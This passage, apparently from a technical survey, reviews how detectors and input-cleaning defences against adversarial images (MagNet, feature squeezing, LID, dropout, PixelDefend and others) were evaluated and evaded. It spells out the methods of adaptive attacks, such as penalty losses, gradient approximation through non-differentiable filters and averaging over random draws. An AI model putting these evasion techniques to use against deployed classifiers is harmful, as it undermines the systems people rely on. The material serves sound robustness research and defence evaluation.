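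CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural CIFAR-10 images and L2 examples. But Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported an AUROC of 100% for the fast gradient sign method and 92.8% for an iterative attack. The size of the changes may explain the disagreement. Hendrycks and Gimpel's fast gradient sign examples changed every colour value by 10 levels. This is an L2 distance of about 2.2, more than ten times the 0.169 required by the L2 attack on Metzen and colleagues' network.

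Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, had already built a similar test on the late components of an inner layer. It was over 99% accurate, but they dropped it. They reasoned that the late components contribute almost nothing to the classification, so an attacker who knew about the test could erase the traces without weakening the attack.

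#### Classifying with fewer components

In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) keep only the coefficients of the first K components and train the classifier on those. The method doesn't flag adversarial inputs, so it isn't strictly a detector, but it rests on the same idea. If adversarial changes lie in the late components, removing those components should force the attacker to make larger changes. They tested the method against attackers who knew about it and claimed that such an attacker needs twice the resources, but conceded that it doesn't solve the problem completely.

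Carlini and Wagner trained 26 MNIST networks of this kind, with K between 9 and 784. Fooling the most robust one, with K = 25, took changes nearly three times as large as fooling the one that kept all 784 components. This supports the claim of Bhagoji and colleagues. But these were fully connected networks, which are easy to attack. Almost any undefended convolutional network was more robust and more accurate (99.5%, against about 97%).

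To separate the two effects, Carlini and Wagner also projected each image onto its first components, turned it back into an image and classified it with a convolutional network. This network was no more robust than one without the projection, so the method helps only a weaker design.

#### Components of the inner layers

Li and Li's main detector collects statistics on the outputs of each convolutional layer, including principal component coefficients, extreme values and percentiles. It then applies a linear classifier to each layer's statistics in turn. On ImageNet photographs and adversarial examples made with Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack, this cascade of classifiers was 83% accurate for one network and 91% for another.

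In Carlini and Wagner's test, the first stage caught 62% of the unaware attacker's L2 examples on MNIST and flagged 37% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it caught 56% and flagged 40%. They report that the full cascade flagged 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images. They didn't report an informed attack.

The last pair of figures may come from a misreading. Carlini and Wagner describe a cascade that rejects an image if any stage flags it. Li and Li describe one in which any stage can classify an image as normal, so an image counts as adversarial only if every stage flags it. The two accounts may refer to different versions of the paper. Suppose there are five independent stages, each as good as the first one on MNIST. If one flag is enough, the cascade rejects 90% of clean images. If all five stages must flag an image, it rejects less than 1% of clean images but only 9% of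 adversarial ones. Neither cascade is a useful detector, so the verdict still holds, although Li and Li would have set the thresholds to let more suspicious images through to the next stage.

### Detectors that compare distributions

Grosse and colleagues also argued that adversarial examples must differ statistically from training data, because the classifier would label them correctly if the two had the same distribution. But a detector may be unable to observe the difference. An adversarial 7 that the network classifies as a 1 differs from training images in the combination of image and correct label, and the detector has only the image. Even a real difference between distributions may also be too small for a given test to find.

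Grosse and colleagues' test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures how far apart two sets of images are. It then shuffles the sets together, splits them at random and measures again, many times over. If only a few of the random splits are as far apart as the original sets, the sets probably come from different sources. Grosse and colleagues found that 50 adversarial examples were often enough for the test to detect a difference. The test can't identify which images in a batch are adversarial, so they also proposed the added class.

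Carlini and Wagner ran the MMD test on L2 adversarial examples made by an attacker unaware of the detector. It found no significant difference with 100 MNIST images, nor with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant changes to detect adversarial examples, because MMD is among the most powerful tests available. The result doesn't fully support this conclusion, since they used the same approximation of MMD as Grosse and colleagues, and a different version might detect a difference. The title of a later paper, *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020), contradicts their conclusion. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that attacks based on optimisation defeat their approach, though these attacks require more computation.

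#### Kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, compare a single image with the training images of the class that the network assigns to it. They make the comparison in the last hidden layer, whose output φ(x) should capture what the image shows better than the raw pixels do. The density of x is

KDE(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ_{s ∈ X_t} exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²)

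where X_t is the set of training images in class t and σ sets how quickly the influence of each one fades. If the density is below a threshold, the detector flags the image.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* prints this formula without the minus sign that appears in Feinman and colleagues' own definition. A training image identical to the input should contribute 1, and one at a distance of 2σ should contribute e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.02. Without the minus sign, the more distant image contributes e⁴ ≈ 55, which would reverse the detector by giving the highest density to the inputs farthest from the training images.

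The density detector caught L2 adversarial examples on MNIST when the attacker was unaware of it. It failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density than the images they came from. An experiment by Feinman and colleagues may explain why. As they ran an iterative attack on MNIST digits, the density under the correct class fell and the density under the wrong class rose, so a successful attack already moves an image towards the training images of its new class.

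To evade the detector on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner used a penalty:

p(x′) = max(−log KDE(x′) − ε, 0)

They set ε to the median of −log KDE over the training images, so the penalty is zero once x′ has a higher density than half of them. The logarithm keeps the penalty from varying over an extreme range. An image at a distance of 10σ from its nearest training image has a density of at most e⁻¹⁰⁰ and a similarly tiny gradient, but its negative logarithm is about 100 and falls smoothly as the image gets closer.

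The attack worked in two phases and, to save time, compared each image with only 100 training images. The mean distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, the point at which Carlini and Wagner say people begin to notice the change. Secrecy gave no extra protection, since an attacker with 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, evaded the detector at the same distance.

### Blurring and random networks

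The last two defences change the input or the network and rely on adversarial examples being fragile. Li and Li suggested replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 square around it. After this change, the correct class was among the top five answers for 73% of the adversarial photographs that their cascade had detected, up from almost none. The figure for the unaltered originals was 86.5%.

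In Carlini and Wagner's test, blurring undid 80% of the unaware attacker's low-confidence L2 examples. High-confidence examples could survive it, but only with three times the distortion. Blurring didn't help against the fully informed attacker, whose mean distance was no larger than without it. Averaging over a square is the same operation as a convolutional layer with fixed weights, so this attacker adds that layer to the front of the network and attacks the result.

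#### The dropout detector

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. Feinman and colleagues leave it on after training and run the network many times on the same image. They expected the answers to agree for a natural image and to vary for an adversarial one. With F₁ to F_L as the probabilities from L runs, the uncertainty is

U(x) = (1/L) · Σᵣ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) · Σᵣ Fᵣ(x)‖²

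U is the variance of each probability across the runs, summed over the classes. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and flagged an image if U exceeded 0.02. This threshold is so strict that an attacker has to make practically every run agree. If 29 runs give the target class with near certainty and one run gives another class, U is 2 × (29/30) × (1/30) ≈ 0.064, more than three times the limit.

Against the unaware attacker, the detector caught 75% of L2 adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, where most of the other detectors had failed. On MNIST it also caught 96% of examples from the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, with a false positive rate below 1%.

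Carlini and Wagner first adapted the attack with the extra class, replacing the detector's logit with U(x) − 0.02. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting examples, so stopping there would have made the defence look partly successful.

The loss was at fault because U depends on probabilities, whose gradients nearly vanish when the network is confident. Suppose that in one of the runs, the true class's logit exceeds the target's by 14. This run's output differs from the others and keeps U high, so it is the run the attacker most needs to change, but its tiny gradient means it hardly affects the search.

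They then left U out of the loss and minimised the sum of the logit margins over K fixed versions of the network. The run with the lead of 14 now adds 14 to the loss and has a gradient of normal size, so the search reduces that lead until the target wins there too. If the target wins in every version, the runs agree, so U is small. This attack evaded the detector 98% of the time.

The attack had to make larger changes, however. On MNIST the mean distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68. The density detector required 3.81, although Carlini and Wagner call 3.68 the largest distortion that any of the defences required. On CIFAR-10 the distance rose to 1.1, about five times the distance without the detector and the largest relative increase in the study. Spread evenly over the image, a change of this size alters each colour value by about five of its 256 levels. Carlini and Wagner judged the change entirely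 imperceptible.

The four-pixel image shows where the extra distance comes from. Suppose the random versions are two classifiers whose margins both start at 1.6 and have weights (4, 2, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 1, 1). The nearest image that fools both is at 0.358, only 5% farther than for the first alone. If the second version instead has weights (1, −4, 2, 2), at right angles to the first, the distance is 0.468, which is 37% farther than for the first alone. The more the versions differ in which direction is harmful, the more randomness protects the network. Carlini and Wagner say that a randomised defence might work if someone found a way to stop adversarial examples from transferring between models.

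For the same reason, the images that evade the dropout detector also transfer well. On MNIST, 90% of them fooled a second network trained on different data, and 98% did so at a mean distance of 4.23. Attacks on the undefended network needed a mean distance of 5.1 for the same transfer rate. If the two experiments are comparable, the partly informed attacker did no worse against the dropout detector than against the undefended network.

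### The ten results

The table gives the share of the unaware attacker's L2 examples that each defence flagged or undid, and the mean L2 distance of the fully informed attacker's examples without and with the defence. "FP" stands for the false positive rate.

| Defence | Dataset | Unaware attacker | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added class | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 → 2.31 |
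| Both of the above | CIFAR-10 | 70% at 40% FP | under 5% farther |
| Network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% at 28% FP | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Late components | MNIST | detected, no rate given | evaded, no distance given |
| Late components | CIFAR-10 | no difference found | not needed |
| Fewer components | MNIST | not reported | up to 3 times farther, but below an undefended convolutional network |
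| Components of inner layers | MNIST | 62% at 37% FP (first stage) | not reported |
| Components of inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 56% at 40% FP (first stage) | not reported |
| Two-sample test | both | not detected | not reported |
| Kernel density | MNIST | detected, no rate given | 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | not detected | not needed |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 → 3.68 |
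| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 5 times farther, to 1.1 |
| Mean blur | MNIST | 80% (low confidence) | no increase |

### Do adversarial images have a property of their own?

Carlini and Wagner conclude that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from natural images. Their evidence against an individual detector is conclusive, because an image that fools the classifier and passes the detector proves that the detector can be evaded. The border pixels also show that a striking difference between adversarial and natural images can come from the dataset and the way one attack works.

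The general conclusion is inferred from ten defences and two datasets of very small images, and the evidence from some of the defences is weaker than the rest. Seven of the ten came without code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them. They tested Li and Li's cascade under a rule that its inventors may not have intended, and Metzen and colleagues' detector apparently without its hardened training. Feinman and colleagues had combined density and uncertainty in one detector, which had an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST, but Carlini and Wagner attacked the two measures separately. An image that evades each measure separately might still be caught by the combined detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel had also suggested combining detectors, arguing that this would force the attacker to make increasingly conspicuous changes.

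On MNIST, images that evade the density or dropout detector are nearly twice as far from the original as the nearest adversarial examples, and their changes are close to being visible. These two properties therefore separate natural digits from the nearest adversarial examples, but not from somewhat more distant ones. On CIFAR-10 the extra distance matters little in practice, because even a fivefold increase left the changes invisible. Still, Carlini and Wagner call dropout the only defence in the study that they had not completely broken, and randomness the most promising direction for further work. They are less positive in their introduction, where they say that the two best defences help only on simple datasets, which doesn't fit the CIFAR-10 result for dropout.

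The study firmly establishes only that an informed attacker could remove every property proposed by 2017 from CIFAR-10 images without visibly changing them, leaving aside the versions and combinations it didn't test. Since the study, a detector's success against an unaware attacker no longer counts as evidence that the detector is secure.

### How to test a new detector

Carlini and Wagner end with five recommendations, which apply equally to later detectors such as MagNet. The papers they examined had not followed most of these recommendations.

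1. Use a strong iterative attack. The fast gradient sign method and JSMA are acceptable as a first check only. Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of their examples and far fewer of the L2 attack's.
2. Show that an informed attack fails. Write a differentiable function that is lowest when the image fools the classifier and passes the detector, and minimise it with a strong attack. If the attack fails, examine the function before crediting the defence, since the dropout detector resisted one loss and not the next.
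3. Report the true and false positive rates together, and at least the true positive rate at 1% false positives. A full ROC curve is better.
4. Test on more than MNIST. The density detector was one of the two best defences there and useless on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner considered CIFAR-10 adequate in 2017 but expected that better defences would call for harder datasets, such as ImageNet.
5. Publish the code, so that others can attack the defence itself and not their own reconstruction of it.

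## Later detectors and input-cleaning defences

A defence can also try to repair every image before classifying it, rather than only rejecting suspicious ones. The repair should undo an attacker's small change and leave a clean image almost as it was. If g is the repair and f the classifier, the defended system computes f(g(x)) for an image x. An attacker who knows g can attack g and f together as one longer network, which is how Carlini and Wagner got past blurring. Later designers therefore kept g secret, made it random, or chose a g without a useful gradient.

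### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, combined a repair step with detectors and built both from autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a simpler internal representation. If it has learned only from clean images, it should reproduce those well and other images badly. MagNet processes an image x in three steps:

1. It runs x through an autoencoder and rejects x if the output differs from it too much. On MNIST, each detector may reject at most 0.1% of clean validation images.
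2. On CIFAR-10, it also compares the classifier's probabilities before and after the autoencoder, and rejects x if they disagree. It first divides the logits by a temperature of 10 or 40, because otherwise the probabilities can be so close to 0 and 1 that they hide the difference.
3. If x passes, MagNet replaces it with the autoencoder's output and classifies that.

The repair works best at low confidence κ, where the changes are small, and the detectors catch more examples at high κ, where the changes are larger. Against an attacker unaware of the defence, MagNet rejected or correctly classified 99.5% of L2 examples, 99.8% of L∞ examples and 92.0% of L0 examples on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 93.7%, 83.0% and 77.5%. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%.

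When the attacker knew the repair step's parameters, the L2 attack always succeeded. Meng and Chen had expected this and claimed security only against a "grey-box" attacker, who knows MagNet's design, settings and training data but not its parameters. The parameters would then work like a secret key. To test this, they trained eight autoencoders for CIFAR-10 and picked one at random for each trial. When an attack targeted one autoencoder, accuracy stayed above 90% with any of the others and was about 81% overall.

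That 81% almost exactly matches the expected value, 7/8 of 92.5%. It shows that an example made for one autoencoder rarely works on another. But a grey-box attacker can train many autoencoders and attack them all together, which Meng and Chen didn't test.

### The attacks of November 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, did test it. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for a single image that fooled all of them:

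minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ f(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σⱼ (Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ)⁺

Here Rⱼ is the repair by autoencoder j, and f is the logit-margin loss with κ = 1. Dⱼ is a detector's score and τⱼ its threshold. Carlini and Wagner searched for the weights c and d together. They made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, so that images that passed had a safety margin. They then tested the images on the defender's 16 autoencoders, which the attack had never used. With random targets, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10.

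This attack is consistent with MagNet's secrecy assumption, since it uses the design and training procedure, which the grey-box attacker may know, and none of the defender's parameters. Meng and Chen had also suggested varying the autoencoders' architecture, which Carlini and Wagner don't report testing. A defender who kept the architectures secret might do better, but that would be a weaker claim than the one Meng and Chen made for MagNet.

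The same paper covers two other defences, for which the L2 attack needed no new terms. APE-GAN repairs images with a network trained to turn adversarial examples back into clean images. Carlini and Wagner simply attacked the repair network and the classifier as one. The noise defence trains the classifier on images with added Gaussian noise and caps each neuron's output at 1. Both attacks always succeeded. The table gives the mean L2 distance for random targets:

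| Defence | Dataset | Undefended | Defended | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 | 37% |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 50% |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 2.04 | 2.17 | 6% |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 67% |
| Noise and capped outputs | MNIST | 2.04 | 2.58 | 26% |
| Noise and capped outputs | CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 20% |

Carlini and Wagner's figures don't support their conclusion that all three defences give about the same increase, roughly 30%. The six increases average 34% but range from 6% to 67%, and both extremes are for APE-GAN. The verdict on the defences still holds, because even APE-GAN's distortion of 0.72 on CIFAR-10, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by only about three of its 256 levels.

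APE-GAN's repair made the adversarial images worse, increasing their mean distance from the originals from 4.3 to 5.8. The attack had found changes that the repair network amplified. These two distances don't match those in the table, so they must refer to other examples or another unit.

#### Getting past MagNet without knowing about it

An attacker may not need to know that MagNet is there. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) made adversarial images by attacking the classifier alone, then tested them against MagNet. At its best κ, the L2 attack got 10% of its examples past MagNet on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10. The attack of Chen and colleagues, which keeps Carlini and Wagner's loss but changes the distance by adding an L1 penalty, got up to 90% through on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10.

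The comparison has weaknesses. Lu and colleagues trained their own MagNet and could not reproduce the original results, so their copy may have been weaker. On MNIST, the successful examples with the L1 penalty also had a larger mean L2 distance, about 2.8 compared with 1.5 for the plain attack. These distances are doubtful, because the same table gives some L1 distances smaller than the corresponding L2 distances, which is impossible if both are in the same units.

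### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) uses simple filters that need no training. One rounds pixel values to fewer levels, another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and a third averages similar patches from different parts of the image. The detector classifies the original image and each filtered version. For each filtered version, it adds up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and the original's, which gives a score between 0 and 2. The detector flags the image if the largest score exceeds a threshold.

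They tested the detector against an attacker who did not know about it and who used Carlini and Wagner's three attacks, among others. Each cell below gives two detection rates, the first for attacks that target the next class in the list and the second for attacks that target the class with the lowest predicted probability. Each rate is based on only about 50 images.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
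|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 91% / 94% | 98% / 100% | 98% / 100% |
| L2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 92% / 100% |
| L∞ | 100% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 98% / 100% |
| Fast gradient sign (untargeted) | 100% | 21% | 43% |
| Clean images flagged | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |

On the colour images, the detector caught nearly all of the strong attacks' examples but missed most of those from the fast gradient sign method, the crudest attack. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because that method makes larger changes, which the filters can't remove. A minimum-norm attack is therefore a poor test of this kind of detector unless the attacker adapts it, because the smallest changes are also the easiest to undo.

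An attacker who knows about the filter may need to change the image only slightly more, as the four-pixel image shows. Suppose the filter rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.25, as in the earlier rounding example. Rounding undoes the nearest L2 adversarial example, at a distance of 0.341, so the classifier gives different answers before and after rounding. If the attacker lowers the third pixel to just under 0.375, it rounds to 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the classifier chooses the target class both times. With the other pixels readjusted, the distance is 0.345, about 1% more.

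The same filter would make the classifier less robust if it were used alone as a defence. Lowering three of the pixels by slightly more than 0.125 moves each of them down a whole level, and the classifier then chooses the target class at a distance of only 0.217. Xu and colleagues warn similarly about rounding to pure black and white. An attacker can submit an image that looks uniformly grey, with pixels at 0.49 and 0.51, and the filter will turn it into any pattern the attacker chooses. They therefore don't propose a single filter as a defence.

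#### The adaptive attacks on feature squeezing

Warren He and colleagues adapted the L2 attack by adding a penalty on the difference between the predictions. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they restarted the search from random points until an example survived rounding. They reported 100% success against an earlier version of the detector. Xu and colleagues ran this attack on their final MNIST detector, which had a threshold of 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The attack succeeded for 68% of images when untargeted, and for 44% and 24% with the two kinds of target.

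Xu and colleagues argue that even these rates overstate the danger, because many of the images were unrecognisable. When they limited the change to any pixel to 0.3, the attack's success rate fell to 1% or less. But they did this by clipping the changes made by an attack built for L2, whose largest change to a pixel averaged 0.79 or more. The ordinary L∞ attack had fooled the same classifier with mean changes of 0.25 to 0.28. A fair test at this limit would adapt the L∞ attack, and they don't report one.

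The success rates of 68%, 44% and 24% are also suspiciously low. An attack with no limit on distance could turn the input into a genuine picture of the target class, which any usable detector would accept, so the failures reflect a poor search.

Random rounding had a similar effect. When Xu and colleagues randomly varied the cutoff between black and white, the attack's success rate fell to 17%, 16% and 8%. It rose to 47%, 35% and 29% when the attacker aimed to fool three different cutoffs at once, though the changes became larger.

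They ran these adaptive tests only on MNIST, where the detector is strictest. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.14, so an attacker whose unfiltered image gets a probability of nearly 100% for the target class needs only about 43% after filtering to pass the detector.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues proposed to recognise adversarial examples by how the distances to their neighbours are spread. Take the k nearest neighbours of x in a sample of images, at distances r₁ to r_k. The estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is

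LID(x) = −1 / ((1/k) · Σᵢ log(rᵢ/r_k))

The LID estimate is high when the neighbours are all about equally far away, as they tend to be in a space of many dimensions. Two neighbours at distances 0.5 and 1 give an LID of 2.9, while neighbours at 0.9 and 1 give 19. The detector computes LID in every layer of the network and learns to use these values to tell adversarial images from others. Ma and colleagues didn't intend it as a defence, but they tried to evade it themselves and failed.

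They had trained it on examples from the L2 attack at κ = 0. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, varied κ, and gave the detector the advantage of training on the same attack at the same κ. They also trained a version on a mixture of all five values. These are the shares of L2 examples that each version caught:

| κ | MNIST, same κ | MNIST, mixed κ | CIFAR-10, same κ | CIFAR-10, mixed κ |
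|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6% | 44.8% | 89.2% | 44.6% |
| 10 | 53.8% | 44.8% | 65.4% | 43.1% |
| 20 | 36.8% | 31.1% | 43.2% | 42.7% |
| 30 | 31.5% | 31.9% | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 40 | 48.9% | 39.2% | 40.4% | 41.7% |

On CIFAR-10, detection fell by more than half between κ = 0 and κ = 20. The attacker knew nothing about the detector and changed only κ in the standard L2 attack. Training the detector on mixed values of κ didn't help, and it halved the detection rate at κ = 0. Lu and colleagues don't give a false positive rate, which makes the detection rates harder to interpret, but the AUROC on CIFAR-10 also fell, from 99% to 83%.

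They also tested examples made on a different network. At κ = 40 on MNIST, about 61% of these got past the detector and fooled the classifier. On CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, the classifier got 96% of the transferred examples right, so the detector did not fail by catching only 1% of them.

### Defences that spoil the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine methods from the ICLR 2018 conference. All but the LID detector were proposed as defences, and their inventors had claimed they were robust against an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from the defence's design. Their attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partly.

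For most of the defences, the study measured distance under L∞ and searched with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps while staying within a fixed distance of the original. It used Carlini and Wagner's formulation only in the two of the nine cases measured under L2. Athalye and colleagues broke the defences by finding a way to get a usable gradient, and they consider the choice of optimiser far less important than using an iterative attack at all.

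Some repairs g, such as rounding or JPEG compression, have no gradient but return an image close to their input. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient as if g did nothing. Each step runs the real repair, takes the classifier's gradient at the repaired image g(x), and uses that gradient to update x. The study calls this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

With the four-pixel image and the five-level filter, the classifier's gradient is (4, 2, 1, 1) everywhere, so each gradient sign step lowers all four pixels by the same amount. The filter's output stays the same until the total change exceeds 0.125. Every pixel then rounds down to 0.25, and the target class leads by 0.4 logits.

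If the repair is random, the attacker averages the gradient over several new random draws at each step. Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack on dropout had instead used a fixed set of random versions. One ICLR defence resizes and pads each image at random. In its original evaluation, accuracy was still 32.8% under an attack that used a fixed set of patterns. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to those patterns, and they reduced accuracy to zero by using new draws at each step.

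The table covers the four defences that change the image before classification. The L∞ limit is about eight of the 256 levels.

| Defence | What it does to the image | Accuracy under earlier attacks | Accuracy in the 2018 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations (ImageNet, L2) | compresses it, or rebuilds it from clean patches | over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
| Random resizing (ImageNet, L∞) | rescales and pads it at random | 32.8% | 0% |
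| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10, L∞) | looks nearby for an image that a generative model finds more probable | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (MNIST, L2) | replaces it with a similar image from a generator | not given | 55% |

Defense-GAN was only partly broken, and its remaining protection comes from an error in its repair step. Its generator can produce adversarial images, which a perfect repair step would leave unchanged. In practice, the search for a similar image is imperfect and changes them, so that attack fails. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time. Defense-GAN wasn't accurate enough on CIFAR-10 to test there.

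Adding a defence can make a network less robust. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to keep 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. BPDA cut this to 30%, while a network with ordinary adversarial training and no encoding kept 47%. The encoded network gained less from adversarial training because it had trained against a weaker attack.

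Athalye and colleagues attacked the LID detector with high-confidence adversarial examples made without knowledge of the detector, and report 5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The idea comes from Carlini and Wagner's work on detectors, but Athalye and colleagues limited the perturbation in L∞, so they presumably used projected gradient descent to find the examples.

### Defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

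By 2020, inventors of defences commonly tested them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences whose inventors had tried to do this. They report that no single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen, so the results cannot be attributed to Carlini and Wagner's attack or any other standard attack alone. They also conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

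Later accounts sometimes oversimplify these studies. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) credits the 2018 study with circumventing all seven defences, though it broke one only partially. It also attributes the thirteen later breaks to similar strategies, whereas Tramèr and colleagues stress how much the attacks had to vary. It concludes that no defence yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to scale. Adversarial training withstands adaptive attacks, but it reduces accuracy on clean images and doesn't protect against other kinds of attack.

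### Is detection easier than classification?

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection is in one sense hardly easier than classification, though it had looked like the easier task.

Call a detector robust at distance ε on an image x if it accepts x with the right class and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the right class or rejects the image. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly manipulated image x̂, the classifier works as follows:

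1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts x̂, output its class.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output the class of that image.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search will always find an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and so within ε of x. The detector is robust up to distance ε, so the class assigned to that image must be right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

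A detector that rejects any image whose two class logits are less than 1.6 apart would accept the original four-pixel image, where the lead is exactly 1.6. To get an image accepted as the target, the attacker has to give the target a lead of 1.6 instead. This shifts the difference between the logits by 3.2, which requires an L∞ change of 0.4. Without the detector, the classification changes at 0.2.

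The example also illustrates the reverse theorem, which makes a detector robust at ε from a classifier robust at ε/2 by rejecting every image that has a different class within ε/2. The price is that the detector also rejects clean images near a boundary. (Tramèr states this theorem for any distance, but the proof needs a point halfway between two images. Under L0, two images that differ in three pixels have no such point.)

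#### What the proof says about published detectors

The proof converts a claim about detection into one about classification. For example, if a detector has a claimed robust accuracy of 90% on CIFAR-10 for L∞ changes of up to 8/255, the claim implies that a classifier can reach 90% at 4/255. The best known figure at 4/255 in 2021, without extra training data, was about 79%. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far better than any known, though none of their inventors had claimed such a breakthrough.

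The conversion's second step searches the region around the input for an image that the detector accepts. For a deep network, no efficient method is guaranteed to find such an image, so the resulting classifier exists in theory but is generally useless in practice. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an efficient robust detector, even if no efficient robust classifier exists.

Tramèr's case against the 12 detectors therefore also assumes that unlimited computation wouldn't make robust classification much easier. He argues that nobody knows how to use extra computation to gain robustness, and that the evidence suggests the obstacle is a shortage of training data. The conversion needs no extra data. This is a reasonable argument for distrusting a surprising result, but it rests on what was known in 2021, which could change. The proof also concerns robustness against every possible change within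 ε, so it doesn't apply to a detector that claims only to catch attackers who don't know about it.

The factor of two gives a rough guide to what the earlier results imply. The kernel density detector didn't quite double the mean distance on MNIST, so its result implies a classifier no more robust than the undefended one. The exception is dropout on CIFAR-10, where the fivefold increase would imply a classifier about two and a half times as robust as the undefended one, if no adversarial examples were nearer than those the attack found.

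## Judging a result obtained with these attacks today

Most robustness claims now report robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one by up to a fixed budget ε. Carlini and Wagner's attacks instead return the distance between each image and the altered version that fools the network. Converting these distances into robust accuracy only requires counting the images whose distance exceeds ε. It is harder to tell whether the attack ran properly, how close its distances are to the smallest possible ones, and whether a newer attack would have found smaller ones.

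### From distances to robust accuracy

The accuracy under attack at ε is the fraction of all images whose distance is greater than ε, with a distance of 0 for every image that the network already misclassifies.

Suppose a network classifies five images correctly, and their nearest adversarial examples are at distances of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90. At a budget of 0.5, two images have no adversarial example within reach, so the robust accuracy is 40%. If a weaker attack finds an adversarial example for the third image only at 0.55, the reported accuracy for the same network is 60%. This error changes the reported accuracy only for budgets between 0.35 and 0.55. At 0.3 both attacks give 60%, and at 0.58 both give 40%.

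A mean distance isn't enough to calculate robust accuracy. The five distances have a mean of 0.43, but if all five images were at exactly 0.43, the robust accuracy at 0.5 would be 0%. The means that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 therefore can't be converted to robust accuracies without the distance for each image. Distances for random targets don't work either, because an attack counts against robust accuracy if it produces any wrong class. The calculation needs the best-case distance for each image, at κ = 0.

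A single run of a minimum-norm attack gives the robust accuracy at every budget. This is useful because the ranking of defences can change with the budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences at a range of L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. The usual benchmark uses only one budget per distance, which for CIFAR-10 is 0.5 under L2 and 8/255 under L∞.

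### How near is the true minimum?

Only a proof can show that no nearer adversarial example exists. In 2017, Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill compared the examples that attacks found with the provably nearest ones, but they could do this only on small networks. For larger networks, researchers compare an attack's result with the nearest example found by any known attack, which is a weaker test.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) applied this measure to 102 implementations of about 20 attacks in *AttackBench*. They ran every attack untargeted, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Each implementation could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. This allows about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps, since each step takes a forward pass to compute the logits and a backward pass to compute the gradient.

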